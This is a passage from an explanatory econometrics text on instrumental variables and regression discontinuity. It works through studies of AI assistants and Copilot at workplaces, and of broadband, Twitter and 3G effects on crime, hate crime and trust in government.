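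| Compliers | No | Yes | 40% | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Never-takers | No | No | 40% | 0 |
| Defiers | Yes | No | 0% | 0 |

The 5 points are the average effect on compliers, which economists call the local average treatment effect. Always-takers use AI in both halves of the company, so any effect on their scores cancels out when the analyst subtracts one half from the other. The ratio would be 5 whether AI raised their scores by 20 points or lowered them by 20. If they gained 20, the average effect on everyone who uses AI in the half with access would be (20 × 20 + 40 × 5) ÷ 60 = 10 points. The analyst can't estimate the effect on always-takers from this data, because none of them went without AI.

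For misuse, the always-takers may be the people who matter most. Committed fraudsters will find a chatbot whatever one provider does, so an instrument that changes use only among casual offenders gives no information about how much AI helps the committed ones. The analyst also cannot identify individual compliers, because a person who has access and uses AI could be either a complier or an always-taker.

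Different instruments also have different compliers. A free trial might attract people who are curious about AI, while a mandate brings in people who would rather avoid it. Two sound studies of the same tool could therefore correctly estimate different effects, such as 5 points and 1 point.

When people without access can't get the AI at all, there are no always-takers, and the complier effect is the effect on everyone who uses it when offered. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial of undergraduates that comes close to this. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, and almost none of the others did. Access raised scores on an immediate test by 7.2 percentage points, so the effect on students who used AI was about 7.2 ÷ 0.7 = 10 points, assuming that permission alone did not change how the other 30% studied.

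### Four conditions

The ratio equals the complier effect only if four conditions hold. Relevance means that the instrument changes AI use, which analysts can check in the data. Independence means that the instrument is unrelated to how well people would otherwise have done. A lottery guarantees this on average, but an employer's policy does not, because companies that encourage AI may also be better managed.

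The exclusion restriction requires the instrument to affect the outcome only through AI use. Suppose a manager gives everyone who receives access a pep talk that raises their scores by 0.5 points, whether or not they use the tool. The access effect becomes 2.5 points and the ratio becomes 2.5 ÷ 0.4 = 6.25, although using AI still adds only 5 points. Assigning access by lottery would not remove this bias, because the lottery winners are the ones who get the talk.

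Monotonicity means that an instrument that leads some people to use AI leads nobody to stop. Some staff might use a private chatbot happily until the company offers a monitored one, then stop for fear of attracting attention. If 10% of staff are such defiers, 50% are compliers and 10% are always-takers, use still rises from 20% to 60%. But if AI adds 5 points to compliers' scores and 15 to defiers', the average score rises by only 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 1 point. Dividing this by the 0.4 rise in use gives an estimate of 2.5 points, less than either group gains from AI.

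### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely changes use. If access raised use only from 20% to 22%, the analyst would divide the access effect by 0.02 instead of 0.4, which multiplies any error in that effect by 50 instead of 2.5. The pep talk would then add 25 points to the estimate instead of 1.25, and a standard error of 0.5 points on the access effect would become about 25 points on the effect of use.

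The change in use is itself an estimate. In a small sample it could be near zero, which would make the ratio very large, or negative, which would reverse the ratio's sign. Weak instruments also tend to pull two-stage estimates towards the ordinary comparison of users and non-users, which brings back the selection bias the instrument was supposed to remove.

Analysts measure an instrument's strength with the F-statistic. For a single instrument, this is its estimated effect on AI use divided by the standard error of that effect, then squared. A common rule of thumb is that F should be at least 10, but economists showed in 2022 that the usual 95% interval can be too narrow unless F exceeds about 100.

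### A lottery for customer-service agents

On 23 January 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to a random 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired customer-service agents on its shopping site Taobao. For four weeks the assistant suggested a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution, which agents could send, edit or ignore. About 18% of the agents with access never used a suggestion, and 6% used one in every chat. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, used the lottery as an instrument for use:

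| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 (average 3.46) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 (average 35%) | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days | No change | No change |

In the data on ratings, access raised the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points. Dividing the effect of access on ratings, 0.042, by 0.228 gives an estimated effect of 0.184 from using a suggestion. Access is a very strong instrument, with an F-statistic of about 1,000. Customers were happier, but their problems were no more likely to stay solved. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't expand what agents could offer, because Alibaba's rules still determined that.

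This study measures use as the share of chats in which an agent uses the assistant, so 0.184 is a projection for an agent who goes from using it in no chats to using it in all of them. The lottery raised the average agent's share by less than 25 percentage points. If agents chose the chats in which the assistant helped most, using it in every chat would add less than 0.184.

Three of the four conditions hold almost by design. Alibaba assigned access at random, access clearly raised use, and agents without access could not use the assistant, which rules out always-takers and defiers. The exclusion restriction is less certain, because an agent could read a suggestion and then type her own reply, which would be recorded as no use. Any benefit from reading would raise the access effect without raising measured use, which would make the ratio too large. Ni and colleagues found no significant change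 among agents with access who never used a suggestion, which is reassuring, but those agents may also have been the least likely to read one.

The fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the trial used the assistant in 39% of chats, compared with 18% for the top fifth, so the average effect gives more weight to low-rated agents. Ni and colleagues estimate that access raised the bottom fifth's ratings by 0.81 points and lowered the top fifth's by 0.28. They suggest that the assistant disrupted the best agents' work, since those agents spent longer away in other customers' chats.

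But agents with unusually low ratings in one month tend to do better in the next, whatever tools they have. Among agents with the assistant, ratings in the bottom fifth rose by 0.80 points in total, so an effect of 0.81 implies no recovery among similar agents without it. The estimate may include some recovery that would have happened anyway. The average effect over all agents does not depend on sorting agents by rating.

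### Copilot at three companies

An offer of AI often comes with emails, training and attention from managers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials from 2022 and 2023, when GitHub Copilot mainly completed lines of code. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before others. The table compares estimates that use this random assignment as an instrument with difference-in-differences estimates that rely on developers' own decisions to adopt Copilot.

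| Change in weekly pull requests from using Copilot | Lottery as instrument | Standard error | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | 13 | +8% |
| Accenture | +18% | 19 | +53% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | +54% | 43 | +2% |
| Combined | +26% | 10 | +6% |

The combined estimate of 26% has a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%, so even with 4,867 developers the trials could not distinguish a small gain from a very large one. The interval is wide partly because developers' output varies enormously from week to week, and partly because the instrument was strong for only a short time.

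At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company gave the control group access too, because those developers had heard about AI coding tools and wanted them. By January 2024, 75.6% of the original treatment group and 64.0% of the control group had adopted Copilot, a gap of 12 points. At the manufacturer, everyone had access within six weeks, which helps explain the standard error of 43 for its estimate.

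Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks when adoption differed most between the two groups. This makes the estimate more precise, but it then mainly reflects those weeks, such as the ones at Microsoft in March 2023, when many developers had only just started using the tool.

The exclusion restriction is also less plausible in later weeks. The analysis counts developers as users from the first time they try Copilot. Once the control group has access, lottery winners and losers can both count as users, even though the winners have had months more practice. If practice helps, the lottery affects output in a way that the yes-or-no measure of use does not capture. The weighting reduces this problem by giving those weeks less influence.

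Accenture's lottery winners could attend a training session, and the company asked their managers to encourage them to use Copilot. The training works through use of Copilot, so the estimate measures the effect of Copilot with training. Attention from managers is a bigger problem, because it might lead developers to submit more code with or without Copilot. But this probably did not inflate the combined estimate. The published estimates and standard errors imply that Accenture contributes about 30% of the weight, and that leaving it out would raise the combined estimate from 26% to about 30%. Microsoft sent only emails, although these described Copilot as improving productivity.

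Accenture also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. Including that trial, using a guess at who had adopted Copilot, lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

The compliers are developers who took up Copilot because their employer offered it. Cui and colleagues suggest that these might be junior staff who still read every email and have the most to gain, or less active developers who write little code and gain less. The difference-in-differences estimates don't show which is right, since they are lower than the lottery estimate at Microsoft but higher at Accenture. The combined estimate is 6% from difference-in-differences and 26% from the lottery. The gap could reflect selection bias in the difference-in-differences estimate, unusually large gains among compliers, or chance.

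### Danish employers who encouraged chatbots

Without a lottery, researchers have to find an instrument in decisions that other people made for their own reasons. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, teaching and accounting. They linked the workers' answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours.

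The latest version of the study mainly uses difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but this gap predated ChatGPT. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the researchers rule out average effects larger than 2%.

People who take up chatbots may have had other reasons to do well or badly after 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard also estimated effects using only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use. Encouragement raised the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot at work by 36 percentage points, with an F-statistic above 3,000. But earnings and hours changed no differently for encouraged workers than for others.

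Dividing an estimate of zero by 0.36 still gives zero, but it widens the margin of error. If the data could rule out only effects of encouragement above 1%, they could rule out only effects on compliers above 1% ÷ 0.36 = 2.8%. The 2% limit comes from comparing users with non-users, so it does not apply to the instrumental variables estimate.

Independence is plausible but far from guaranteed. Firms that encouraged AI use were somewhat younger, more productive and more often privately owned, but firms' recorded characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Workers under different policies had also followed similar paths before ChatGPT. Still, managers who expected a good year might have been more willing to try AI. Workers who like chatbots may also be more likely to notice that their employer approves of them. The researchers checked for this by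 replacing each worker's answer about encouragement with coworkers' answers, and the results for employment at the workplace held.

Encouragement could also have affected earnings other than through chatbot use. Among encouraging employers, 39% provided training and 61% provided a company chatbot. Some workers, including some who had never used a chatbot, also took on new tasks such as checking AI output and writing rules for its use. About 10% of teachers who did not use AI reported extra work because of it, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use.

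These paths undermine a finding of no effect only if they cancelled a real effect of AI use. Any rise in pay from greater productivity would have had to be offset by an equal loss from something else done by employers who encouraged AI use. That is possible, but less likely than a small or absent effect, especially as the researchers found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, whose pay systems differ widely. Chatbots could still have saved time without affecting earnings, because employers need not pay more for faster work.

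The compliers are workers who used a chatbot because their employer encouraged it. Where employers did not promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one anyway. These always-takers may have gained more than the compliers, because people who expect a large benefit need no encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard's model also predicts that employers' initiatives tend to draw in people who gain less. The instrumental variables estimate does not cover the always-takers, but the main analysis includes them and found no rise in their earnings either.

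The study found one clear association, between chatbot use and changing occupation. By December 2024, chatbot users were working more hours in their latest occupation than non-users, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job, which means that more of them had recently moved into it. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people enter new fields. But people who had been at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use since before ChatGPT were no more likely than others to change occupation, although encouragement greatly increased use. That pattern fits at least as well with the alternative explanation that newcomers to a job are keener to use a chatbot.

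### A quota of 200 queries a month

Some employers now require staff to use AI and track how much they use it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office and sales staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Fewer than 15% tried it in the first month, so the company ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine repeat offenders about 2% of their monthly pay. Another 40% of staff used the assistant for the first time over the next two months.

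Much of the AI use under the quota was for show, so the quota is not as strong an instrument as it appears. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220, and queries surged near the end of each month. About 31% of queries repeated an earlier one word for word or were unrelated to work.

In July the company cut the quota to 100, and its branches applied the change at different times. Gong and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare branches that had switched with those that had not. The lower quota reduced queries by 29 per employee per month, or 30%, and raised sales by 7% among the sales staff.

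The quota would be a bad instrument, and Gong and colleagues did not use it as one. If sales staff cut their queries as much as everyone else, dividing 7% by −29 would imply that each extra query lowers monthly sales by about 0.24%, so 100 more queries would lower a salesperson's sales by roughly a quarter. A more plausible explanation is that staff had been wasting time on filling the quota and spent some of it on customers once the target fell. The exclusion restriction fails because the quota affects sales through staff time, apart from any help or harm from the AI's answers.

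The quota also fails the relevance condition for work-related use, the kind that matters here. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall in queries, and the change in other work-related queries was small and not statistically significant. Because the quota strongly affected the total number of queries, an analyst who had only the query counts would have mistaken it for a strong instrument.

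The timing of the change was not random either. Headquarters announced it in an informal memo, which 19 branches acted on at once, while 15 kept enforcing the old quota until the end of the year. Sales trends had been similar in both groups beforehand, but the branches that responded quickly to an ambiguous memo may also have been better run in ways that helped their sales later.

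## Exclusion-restriction failures in studies of broadband and social media

The query quota at the Chinese medical-device company violated the exclusion restriction because it also affected sales through staff time. Economists have argued for longer about this problem in studies of broadband, mobile internet and social media. These technologies reached some places years before others, and economists have used the rollouts to study crime, hatred, distrust and depression.

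### The size of the bias

Suppose an outcome depends on how much people use a technology and also, directly, on the instrument:

Outcome = τ × use + γ × instrument + everything else

Here τ is the effect of use, the same for everyone to keep things simple, and γ is the direct effect that the exclusion restriction rules out. If the instrument raises use by π, it raises the outcome by π × τ through use and by γ directly. Dividing the total by π gives the instrumental variables estimate:

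Estimate = (π × τ + γ) ÷ π = τ + γ ÷ π

The bias is therefore the direct effect divided by the instrument's effect on use. Suppose a provider launches a chatbot in some regions before others, which raises the share of small firms using AI by 5 percentage points. The launch publicity also prompts an extra 1% of firms to report a fraud they would otherwise have ignored. The bias is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 points, so AI use would appear to raise a firm's chance of reporting a fraud by 20 points even if it had no effect. If the launch had raised use by 50 points, the same publicity would have caused a bias of only 2 points.

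More data doesn't reduce this bias, and a high F-statistic doesn't guard against it, because F measures how precisely the analyst has estimated π, while the bias depends on the size of π. With enough firms, a 5-point effect on use could have an F in the thousands.

### Broadband and sex crime in Norway

Between 2000 and 2008, a Norwegian public programme extended broadband across the country. Because funding was limited, some municipalities got access points years before others. In *Broadband Internet*, Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2013) used the rollout as an instrument for internet use. They found that internet use led to substantially more reports of rape and other sex crimes, and more charges and convictions.

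Hvide, Meling and colleagues (2024), in *Broadband Internet and the Stock Market Investments of Individual Investors*, applied a very similar method to the same rollout and set out the method's assumptions in detail. They used each municipality's coverage in one year as the instrument for its broadband use in the next, and compared changes within municipalities. Average coverage rose from 11% of households in 2002 to 39% in 2004 and 86% in 2006.

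They first checked whether a municipality's earlier characteristics predicted when it got broadband. Income and education did not, but densely populated places got it sooner. This probably biased the results little, because urban and rural municipalities had followed similar trends in share ownership from 1994 to 2000, and separate estimates for the two were almost identical.

The exclusion restriction needed a different defence. New cables might raise house prices, or make local firms more productive and so raise wages. Either would violate the restriction by giving people more money to invest, including people with no broadband at home. If people instead learned about investment funds online, the effect would run through household broadband use and would be part of what the researchers wanted to measure. Hvide and colleagues call this kind of path a mechanism.

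The same distinction applies to crime. According to ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, another study of the Norwegian rollout found that broadband shortened job vacancies by 9%. If employers with broadband filled jobs faster and local unemployment fell, crime might change even among people who never went online, which would violate exclusion. *How the Internet Changed the Market for Print Media* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2020) estimates that internet adoption caused 40% of the 30% fall in Norwegian print circulation between 2000 and 2010. If reading fewer newspapers affected crime, that would not violate exclusion, because the effect would come from household internet use.

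Small violations of the exclusion restriction can cause large bias here, because full coverage raised broadband use by only 11 percentage points within a year. The estimate divides the effect of coverage by 0.11, which multiplies any direct effect of coverage by about nine. Hvide and colleagues estimate that 10 points more broadband use raised the share of people who owned stocks or funds by 0.7 points, which implies that full coverage raised the share by only about 0.8 points in the following year. If 0.4 of those points came from higher wages or house prices, broadband use would account for only half of the estimated effect.

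### More offences or more reports

Even if exclusion holds in the sex-crime study, the result could mislead, because police record only the offences they hear about. Bhuller and colleagues separated three ways internet use could change recorded sex crime. Victims might become more likely to report (the reporting effect). Offenders and potential victims might meet more often, or less often if they stay at home (the matching effect). Some people might become more likely to offend, for instance after watching more pornography (the direct effect on offending). Despite its name, the direct effect doesn't violate exclusion, because it operates through internet use.

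Charges and convictions rose along with reports, so it is unlikely that broadband only increased the number of weak complaints. But if broadband encouraged victims with strong cases to come forward, convictions would rise even if the number of offences did not. More direct evidence, from data on victims' reporting behaviour, also gave no sign that reporting explained the increase. The researchers concluded that the direct effect on offending was positive and not negligible.

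*The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017) reached a different result using the layout of Germany's telephone network, which dates from the 1960s. Households more than 4,200 metres from a distribution point could not get broadband over the telephone line, although their phones worked as well as anyone's. Nolte used this cutoff as an instrument for broadband availability and found no effect on rape and a fall in child sexual abuse of 0.059 cases per 10,000 people for each extra point of availability.

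That estimate is too large to apply to the average municipality. At the average availability of 84%, it would imply about five fewer cases per 10,000 people, but the rate before broadband was only about one. Even the smallest of Nolte's alternative estimates, 0.023, would imply two fewer. The effect may have been larger in the outlying places where distance determined access, but a small direct effect of remoteness, magnified by the division, could also produce an estimate this large.

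Nolte found weak evidence that broadband increased reporting, and some German states already had online crime-report forms. More reporting would hide a fall in offences, so the true fall could be larger than the estimate. The two countries' results could both be right, since offenders, policing and the instruments' compliers differ, but the conflict between them weakens any general claim about the internet and sex crime.

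### Twitter and hate crime

In March 2007, Twitter promoted itself at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, by showing tweets on screens in the main hallways and letting people sign up by text message. Daily tweets rose from about 20,000 to 60,000. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Mueller and Schwarz, 2022) used the home counties of people who joined at the festival as an instrument for Twitter use in 2015. It tested whether anti-Muslim hate crimes rose faster in high-use counties after Donald Trump began his presidential campaign in June 2015.

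The instrument is the number of the festival's Twitter followers in each county who joined in March 2007. The researchers controlled for followers who had joined in 2006, so that the instrument would not simply measure local interest in technology festivals. Counties with more March 2007 joiners had more Twitter users eight years later, with an F-statistic between 57 and 98. The number of 2006 joiners predicted little once the researchers added other controls.

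They estimated that a county one standard deviation higher in Twitter use, meaning nearly six times as many users, had a 32% larger increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes. The festival created much smaller differences in use, with one standard deviation more joiners raising it by about 15%. Based on the published estimates, that corresponds to an extra rise in hate crimes of only about 2%. The 32% is therefore scaled up from a much smaller difference. It is also not strictly a percentage of crimes, because the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms.

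Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025) reproduced the 32% estimate in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*. The relationship was weaker when they weighted counties by population, and stronger in urban areas than in rural ones. A replication that uses the same instrument can confirm the calculation, but it can't show whether the festival affected hate crime only through Twitter.

People who joined Twitter at the festival may also have brought home other new services, in which case the estimate would reflect social media in general, not just Twitter. Police in the same counties might also have become more willing to record an assault as a hate crime after 2015. The count depends on judgement, since an officer decides whether an incident might be a hate crime and specially trained officers then review it. Mueller and Schwarz had no county data that could separate changes in recording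 from changes in offending. A national survey suggests that victims were, if anything, slightly less likely to go to the police after 2015, but a national average does not show differences between counties.

Another of their results makes it harder to rule out a recording effect. Total hate crimes also rose 31% more in high-Twitter counties, although anti-Muslim crimes are a small share of the total. This could mean that Twitter spread hostility of many kinds, or that police forces had become more alert to every kind of hate crime.

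Mueller and Schwarz used Trump's golf days as a second instrument, this time for the effect of his own tweets about Muslims. He probably played golf on 92 days in 2017, and he averaged 0.22 tweets about Muslims on those days, compared with 0.10 on other days. The instrumented estimate of the tweets' effect on hate crimes two days later was 18 times the ordinary regression estimate. Ordinary estimates can be too low, but with a gap that wide, the instrument may have magnified a small direct link between golf days and hate crimes, such as one caused by golf days falling on holidays. Mueller and Schwarz treat this result as suggestive.

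### Lightning, 3G and trust in government

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G mobile coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, government approval fell where 3G spread. In Europe, governing parties lost votes, populist opposition parties gained votes, and other opposition parties were unaffected.

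Governments and phone companies choose where to build 3G, and they may favour regions that are already changing politically. Guriev and colleagues therefore used lightning as an instrument, taking strike locations from a network of more than 50 universities. Lightning damages masts and disrupts their power supply, so operators extended 3G more slowly in places with frequent strikes.

But lightning also comes with storms, which can affect approval of the government by routes other than 3G. In an invented example, frequent lightning lowers 3G coverage by 10 points, and the power cuts it causes lower approval by 0.5 points. The bias is −0.5 ÷ −0.10 = +5 points, which would make 3G look better for governments than it was. If the storms instead brought farmers rain and raised approval by 0.5 points, the bias would be −5 points and 3G would look worse than it was. An analyst who knows only that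 storms affect approval can't tell the direction of the bias.

Comparing each region with itself over time removes permanent differences, so storms bias the estimate only if approval was changing at a different rate in stormy regions for reasons other than 3G. The effect of 3G appeared only in countries that did not censor the internet. Power cuts annoy people under censorship too, so the pattern fits better with people reading criticism of their governments online than with anger over power cuts. This evidence isn't decisive, because people in countries that censor the internet may also hesitate to tell pollsters what they think. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G raised approval, rather than lowered it, in the few countries with the least corruption.

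### Instruments that many studies share

Rain is a popular instrument because nobody controls it. Researchers have used it to study the effects of farm income on civil war and of turnout on elections. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviews 289 studies and counts 194 variables that they link to the weather. Each could be a path that violates the exclusion restriction in studies that use rain as an instrument for something else. If rain both lowers farm income and keeps protesters at home, a study that uses it to isolate the effect of either one on unrest has to account for the other. Mellon's sensitivity analysis indicates that many of these links are strong enough to overturn published results.

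Rain's effect on another variable violates the exclusion restriction only if that variable affects the outcome other than through the treatment. Checking one possible path is seldom enough. A study of African civil wars found that rain did not change the extent of usable roads, which could have affected the fighting directly. A World Bank blog post calls this check suggestive but not definitive, since heavy seasonal rain in Zambia cuts off whole districts for months.

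For other popular instruments, published studies can help identify possible violations of the exclusion restriction. The Norwegian broadband rollout has been used to study productivity, hiring, trade, newspapers, share ownership and sex crime. Most of these studies concern household use, so the effects they find may be mechanisms through which household use affects other outcomes. But the studies of firms' use describe a second treatment that arrived at the same time as household use. ChatGPT outages could have the same problem. If an outage slows journalists as well as investors, there is less news to trade on, and a study that attributes the whole fall in trading to investors' own use of ChatGPT will overstate the effect of that use.

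### Facebook without an instrument

Facebook opened to one college after another from 2004 before it admitted the general public in 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) linked the opening dates to a long-running survey of student health, and compared changes at colleges that had just got the site with changes at others. Facebook's arrival raised depression by 9% and generalised anxiety disorder by 12%, as Todesco (2022) reports in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The researchers think the likely cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers.

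This design estimates the effect of Facebook's arrival at a college, so it does not need the exclusion restriction. The arrival may have harmed students who never had an account, for example because they missed parties that others organised on the site, and the estimate should include that harm. In an instrumental variables estimate, the same harm would violate the exclusion restriction, because dividing the effect of the arrival by the share of students who joined would attribute that harm to users.

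The design still requires parallel trends, and colleges didn't get Facebook in random order. It began at Harvard and spread first to other selective universities, where students' mental health might have followed a different trend even without Facebook. Friendships between students at different colleges could also have spread some of the effect to the comparison group, which would make the estimate too small.

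The site that students joined was also very different from later social media. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a critical blog post, describes a site with profiles and friend lists but no content feed or general photo sharing. Estimates from the first years of AI chatbots will likewise become outdated as chatbots change.

### Three checks

Analysts who do need the effect of use can look for a direct effect of the instrument in three ways. The first is to test a negative-control outcome, something the technology can't plausibly affect. Mueller and Schwarz found that the festival instrument did not predict changes in property crime. Nolte found no effect of broadband on crimes other than sex crime and homicide. These results make it unlikely that the instruments tracked a general change in crime or policing. They don't rule out a change specific to the outcome of interest, such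 as police taking hate crimes more seriously while recording car theft as before.

A negative-control result must also be precise to be reassuring. If the instrument raises use by 5 points, and the 95% interval for its effect on the negative control runs from −1 to +1 point, the data are compatible with a bias of up to 20 points in either direction.

Researchers can also test the instrument in places or periods where it should have no effect. Mueller and Schwarz repeated their analysis with followers of other festivals, including Coachella and Lollapalooza, and found that the number who joined Twitter around those events did not predict hate crimes. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) runs a similar test on Norwegian elections by estimating the "effect" on turnout of rain that fell on other days. Because neighbouring places share both weather and trends, standard tests can find a nonexistent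 effect in up to 99% of cases in the paper's simulations. Lightning and broadband coverage are also geographically clustered, so this kind of placebo test would suit studies that use them as instruments.

The second check looks at people or places whose use the instrument cannot change, so any effect it has on their outcomes must be direct rather than through use. In India, farm incomes downstream of dams depend much less on rainfall, yet rain predicted riots there about as well as elsewhere, so it probably affected riots through something other than farm income. Circumstances must determine in advance who belongs to the group. Alibaba's agents who had the assistant and never used a suggestion don't qualify, because they chose not to use it. The check also assumes that the direct effect is the same in the tested group as in everyone else, which is doubtful if, say, the only people an AI launch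 can't reach are those without internet access.

Bounds, the third approach, replace the assumption of no direct effect with a range of plausible ones. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, showed how to calculate the resulting range of estimates, including sampling error. Ignoring sampling error, the analyst subtracts each plausible value of γ from the instrument's effect on the outcome before dividing by π. The table does this for two invented instruments that both give an estimate of 5 points if the direct effect is zero:

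| Assumed direct effect | Instrument raises use by 40 points and the outcome by 2 | Instrument raises use by 5 points and the outcome by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Between 0 and 0.1 points | 4.75 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 points | 3.75 to 5 | −5 to 5 |

With the first instrument, the conclusion holds even under a fairly large violation, but with the second, a direct effect of 0.25 points would be enough to overturn it. Conley and colleagues applied the method to studies of retirement saving, the demand for margarine and the returns to schooling, and the results remained informative in two of the three.

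The same arithmetic works for Twitter. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to Twitter, recorded hate crimes grew 1% more for each standard deviation of festival joiners. That would remove nearly half of the 2% difference behind the estimate, which would fall from 32% to about 17%.

The weakness of bounds is that someone has to choose the range for the instrument's direct effect on the outcome. *Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) proposes estimating that effect in a group whose use the instrument cannot change, then using the estimate in Conley's method. The range then comes from data, although it still depends on the group resembling everyone else.

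### How AI rollouts break exclusion

AI models are usually introduced alongside other changes. An employer may switch on a chatbot as part of a new office package with better search and shared documents, and a provider may add voice calls in the same update as a stronger model. If the analyst measures only chatbot use, the estimated effect of the chatbot will include gains from everything else in the package. Redefining the treatment as the whole package solves this problem, but the estimate is then of little use for judging the model itself.

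Providers often tighten their safeguards when they release a model, and some safeguards affect people who don't use the model. If a classifier stops a scammer from getting help, the effect runs through AI use, so the exclusion restriction holds. It fails if the provider also starts reporting scam networks to banks and messaging companies, because this disrupts scammers who have never used its product. Suppose a release raises offenders' AI use by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.4 points to the share of targets they defraud, while the reports remove 0.3. The estimated effect of use is then 0.1 ÷ 0.10 = 1 point, when the true effect is 4. Such safeguards make a model look less useful to criminals than it is.

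Publicity can bias the estimate in either direction. News of a launch may encourage people to attempt fraud with whatever tools they have, and it may also make potential victims more suspicious. Comparing countries with and without access removes some of this bias, because people in countries without access also see the news.

Reporting tools raise the same question the Norwegian researchers faced: whether a rise in complaints reflects more offences or more reporting. When a victim complains on a chatbot's advice, the extra report comes through AI use, so the exclusion restriction holds. The restriction fails if a police force introduces a simpler complaint form in the month of an AI launch, because the form also affects reporting by people who have never used a chatbot. Confirmed losses in bank records would be less sensitive than complaint totals to both chatbot advice and the new form.

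Richer places often get new technology first because they have more customers who will pay for it. This violates independence rather than the exclusion restriction, but it biases the estimate in the same way. The γ in the formula becomes the extra change that early places would have had without the AI, and the analyst still divides it by π. For example, fraud losses may be growing faster in richer places simply because fraudsters find bigger targets there. Analysts can repeat the Norwegian test by checking whether earlier income, density or crime trends predict the date of access, if AI companies publish when and where they launched each product.

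## Regression discontinuity at eligibility thresholds

Companies sometimes use a number, such as a user's age, a risk score or the amount a customer has spent, to decide who gets an AI tool. That number is the running variable, and the value at which access changes is the cutoff. A regression discontinuity design compares people just either side of the cutoff, who are usually very similar, although only those on one side get access. Economists have long used this design to study minimum drinking ages and scholarships that depend on a test score.

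### The jump at the cutoff

Suppose a bank gives an AI assistant to staff who score at least 70 on an internal test. People who score 90 would probably sell more than people who score 50 even without the assistant, so comparing everyone above 70 with everyone below it would be misleading. But someone who scores 70 differs little from someone who scores 69. If sales rise smoothly with the score and then jump at 70, gradual differences in ability can't explain the jump.

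Writing X for the running variable, Y for the outcome and c for the cutoff, the effect is:

Effect at the cutoff = average of Y as X approaches c from above − average of Y as X approaches c from below

This requires continuity, the assumption that average outcomes would have passed smoothly through the cutoff if nobody had received the AI.

Few people score exactly 69 or 70, so analysts include everyone within a chosen distance, called the bandwidth, of the cutoff. Suppose each extra test point goes with 0.5 more sales a month and the assistant adds 4 sales a month. With a bandwidth of 10 points, the two groups' average scores differ by about 10, so the raw gap in sales is about 9. Local linear regression corrects for this by fitting a separate straight line on each side and measuring the gap between the lines at the cutoff, which is 4.

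A wider bandwidth includes more people and so makes the estimate less noisy, but it can bias the estimate because a straight line may fit the wider range of scores badly. *Optimal Bandwidth Choice for Robust Bias Corrected Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) describes the bandwidth as the key choice, and prefers straight lines because more flexible curves behave poorly near the edge of the data, where the analyst needs the estimate. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) advises against fitting one curve to the full range of scores.

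The design needs a lot of data near the cutoff. If n people are spread evenly across the bandwidth and σ is the standard deviation of their outcomes, the standard error is about 4σ/√n. In a randomised trial with two equal groups it is 2σ/√n, so the discontinuity design needs about four times as many people for the same precision.

The design is sharp if everyone above the cutoff uses the AI and nobody below it does. It is fuzzy if crossing the cutoff only changes the chance of use. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) gives the formula for the fuzzy version:

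Effect on compliers at the cutoff = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the probability of use

This is the instrumental variables ratio, with the cutoff as the instrument, so it also requires the exclusion restriction and monotonicity.

### Free Copilot for open-source maintainers

GitHub launched Copilot as a paid product on 21 June 2022, at $10 a month, but gave it free to maintainers of popular open-source projects. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) uses the programme's eligibility cutoff to estimate how access to Copilot affected maintainers' work. GitHub supplied data and funding for the study, and two of the five researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

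GitHub ranked projects by criteria it kept secret. Each developer received the best rank among the projects they helped maintain. Developers ranked below a cutoff, which the researchers rescaled to zero, qualified for a year of free access, after which GitHub checked their eligibility again. GitHub did not notify developers who qualified, so they found out only if they applied.

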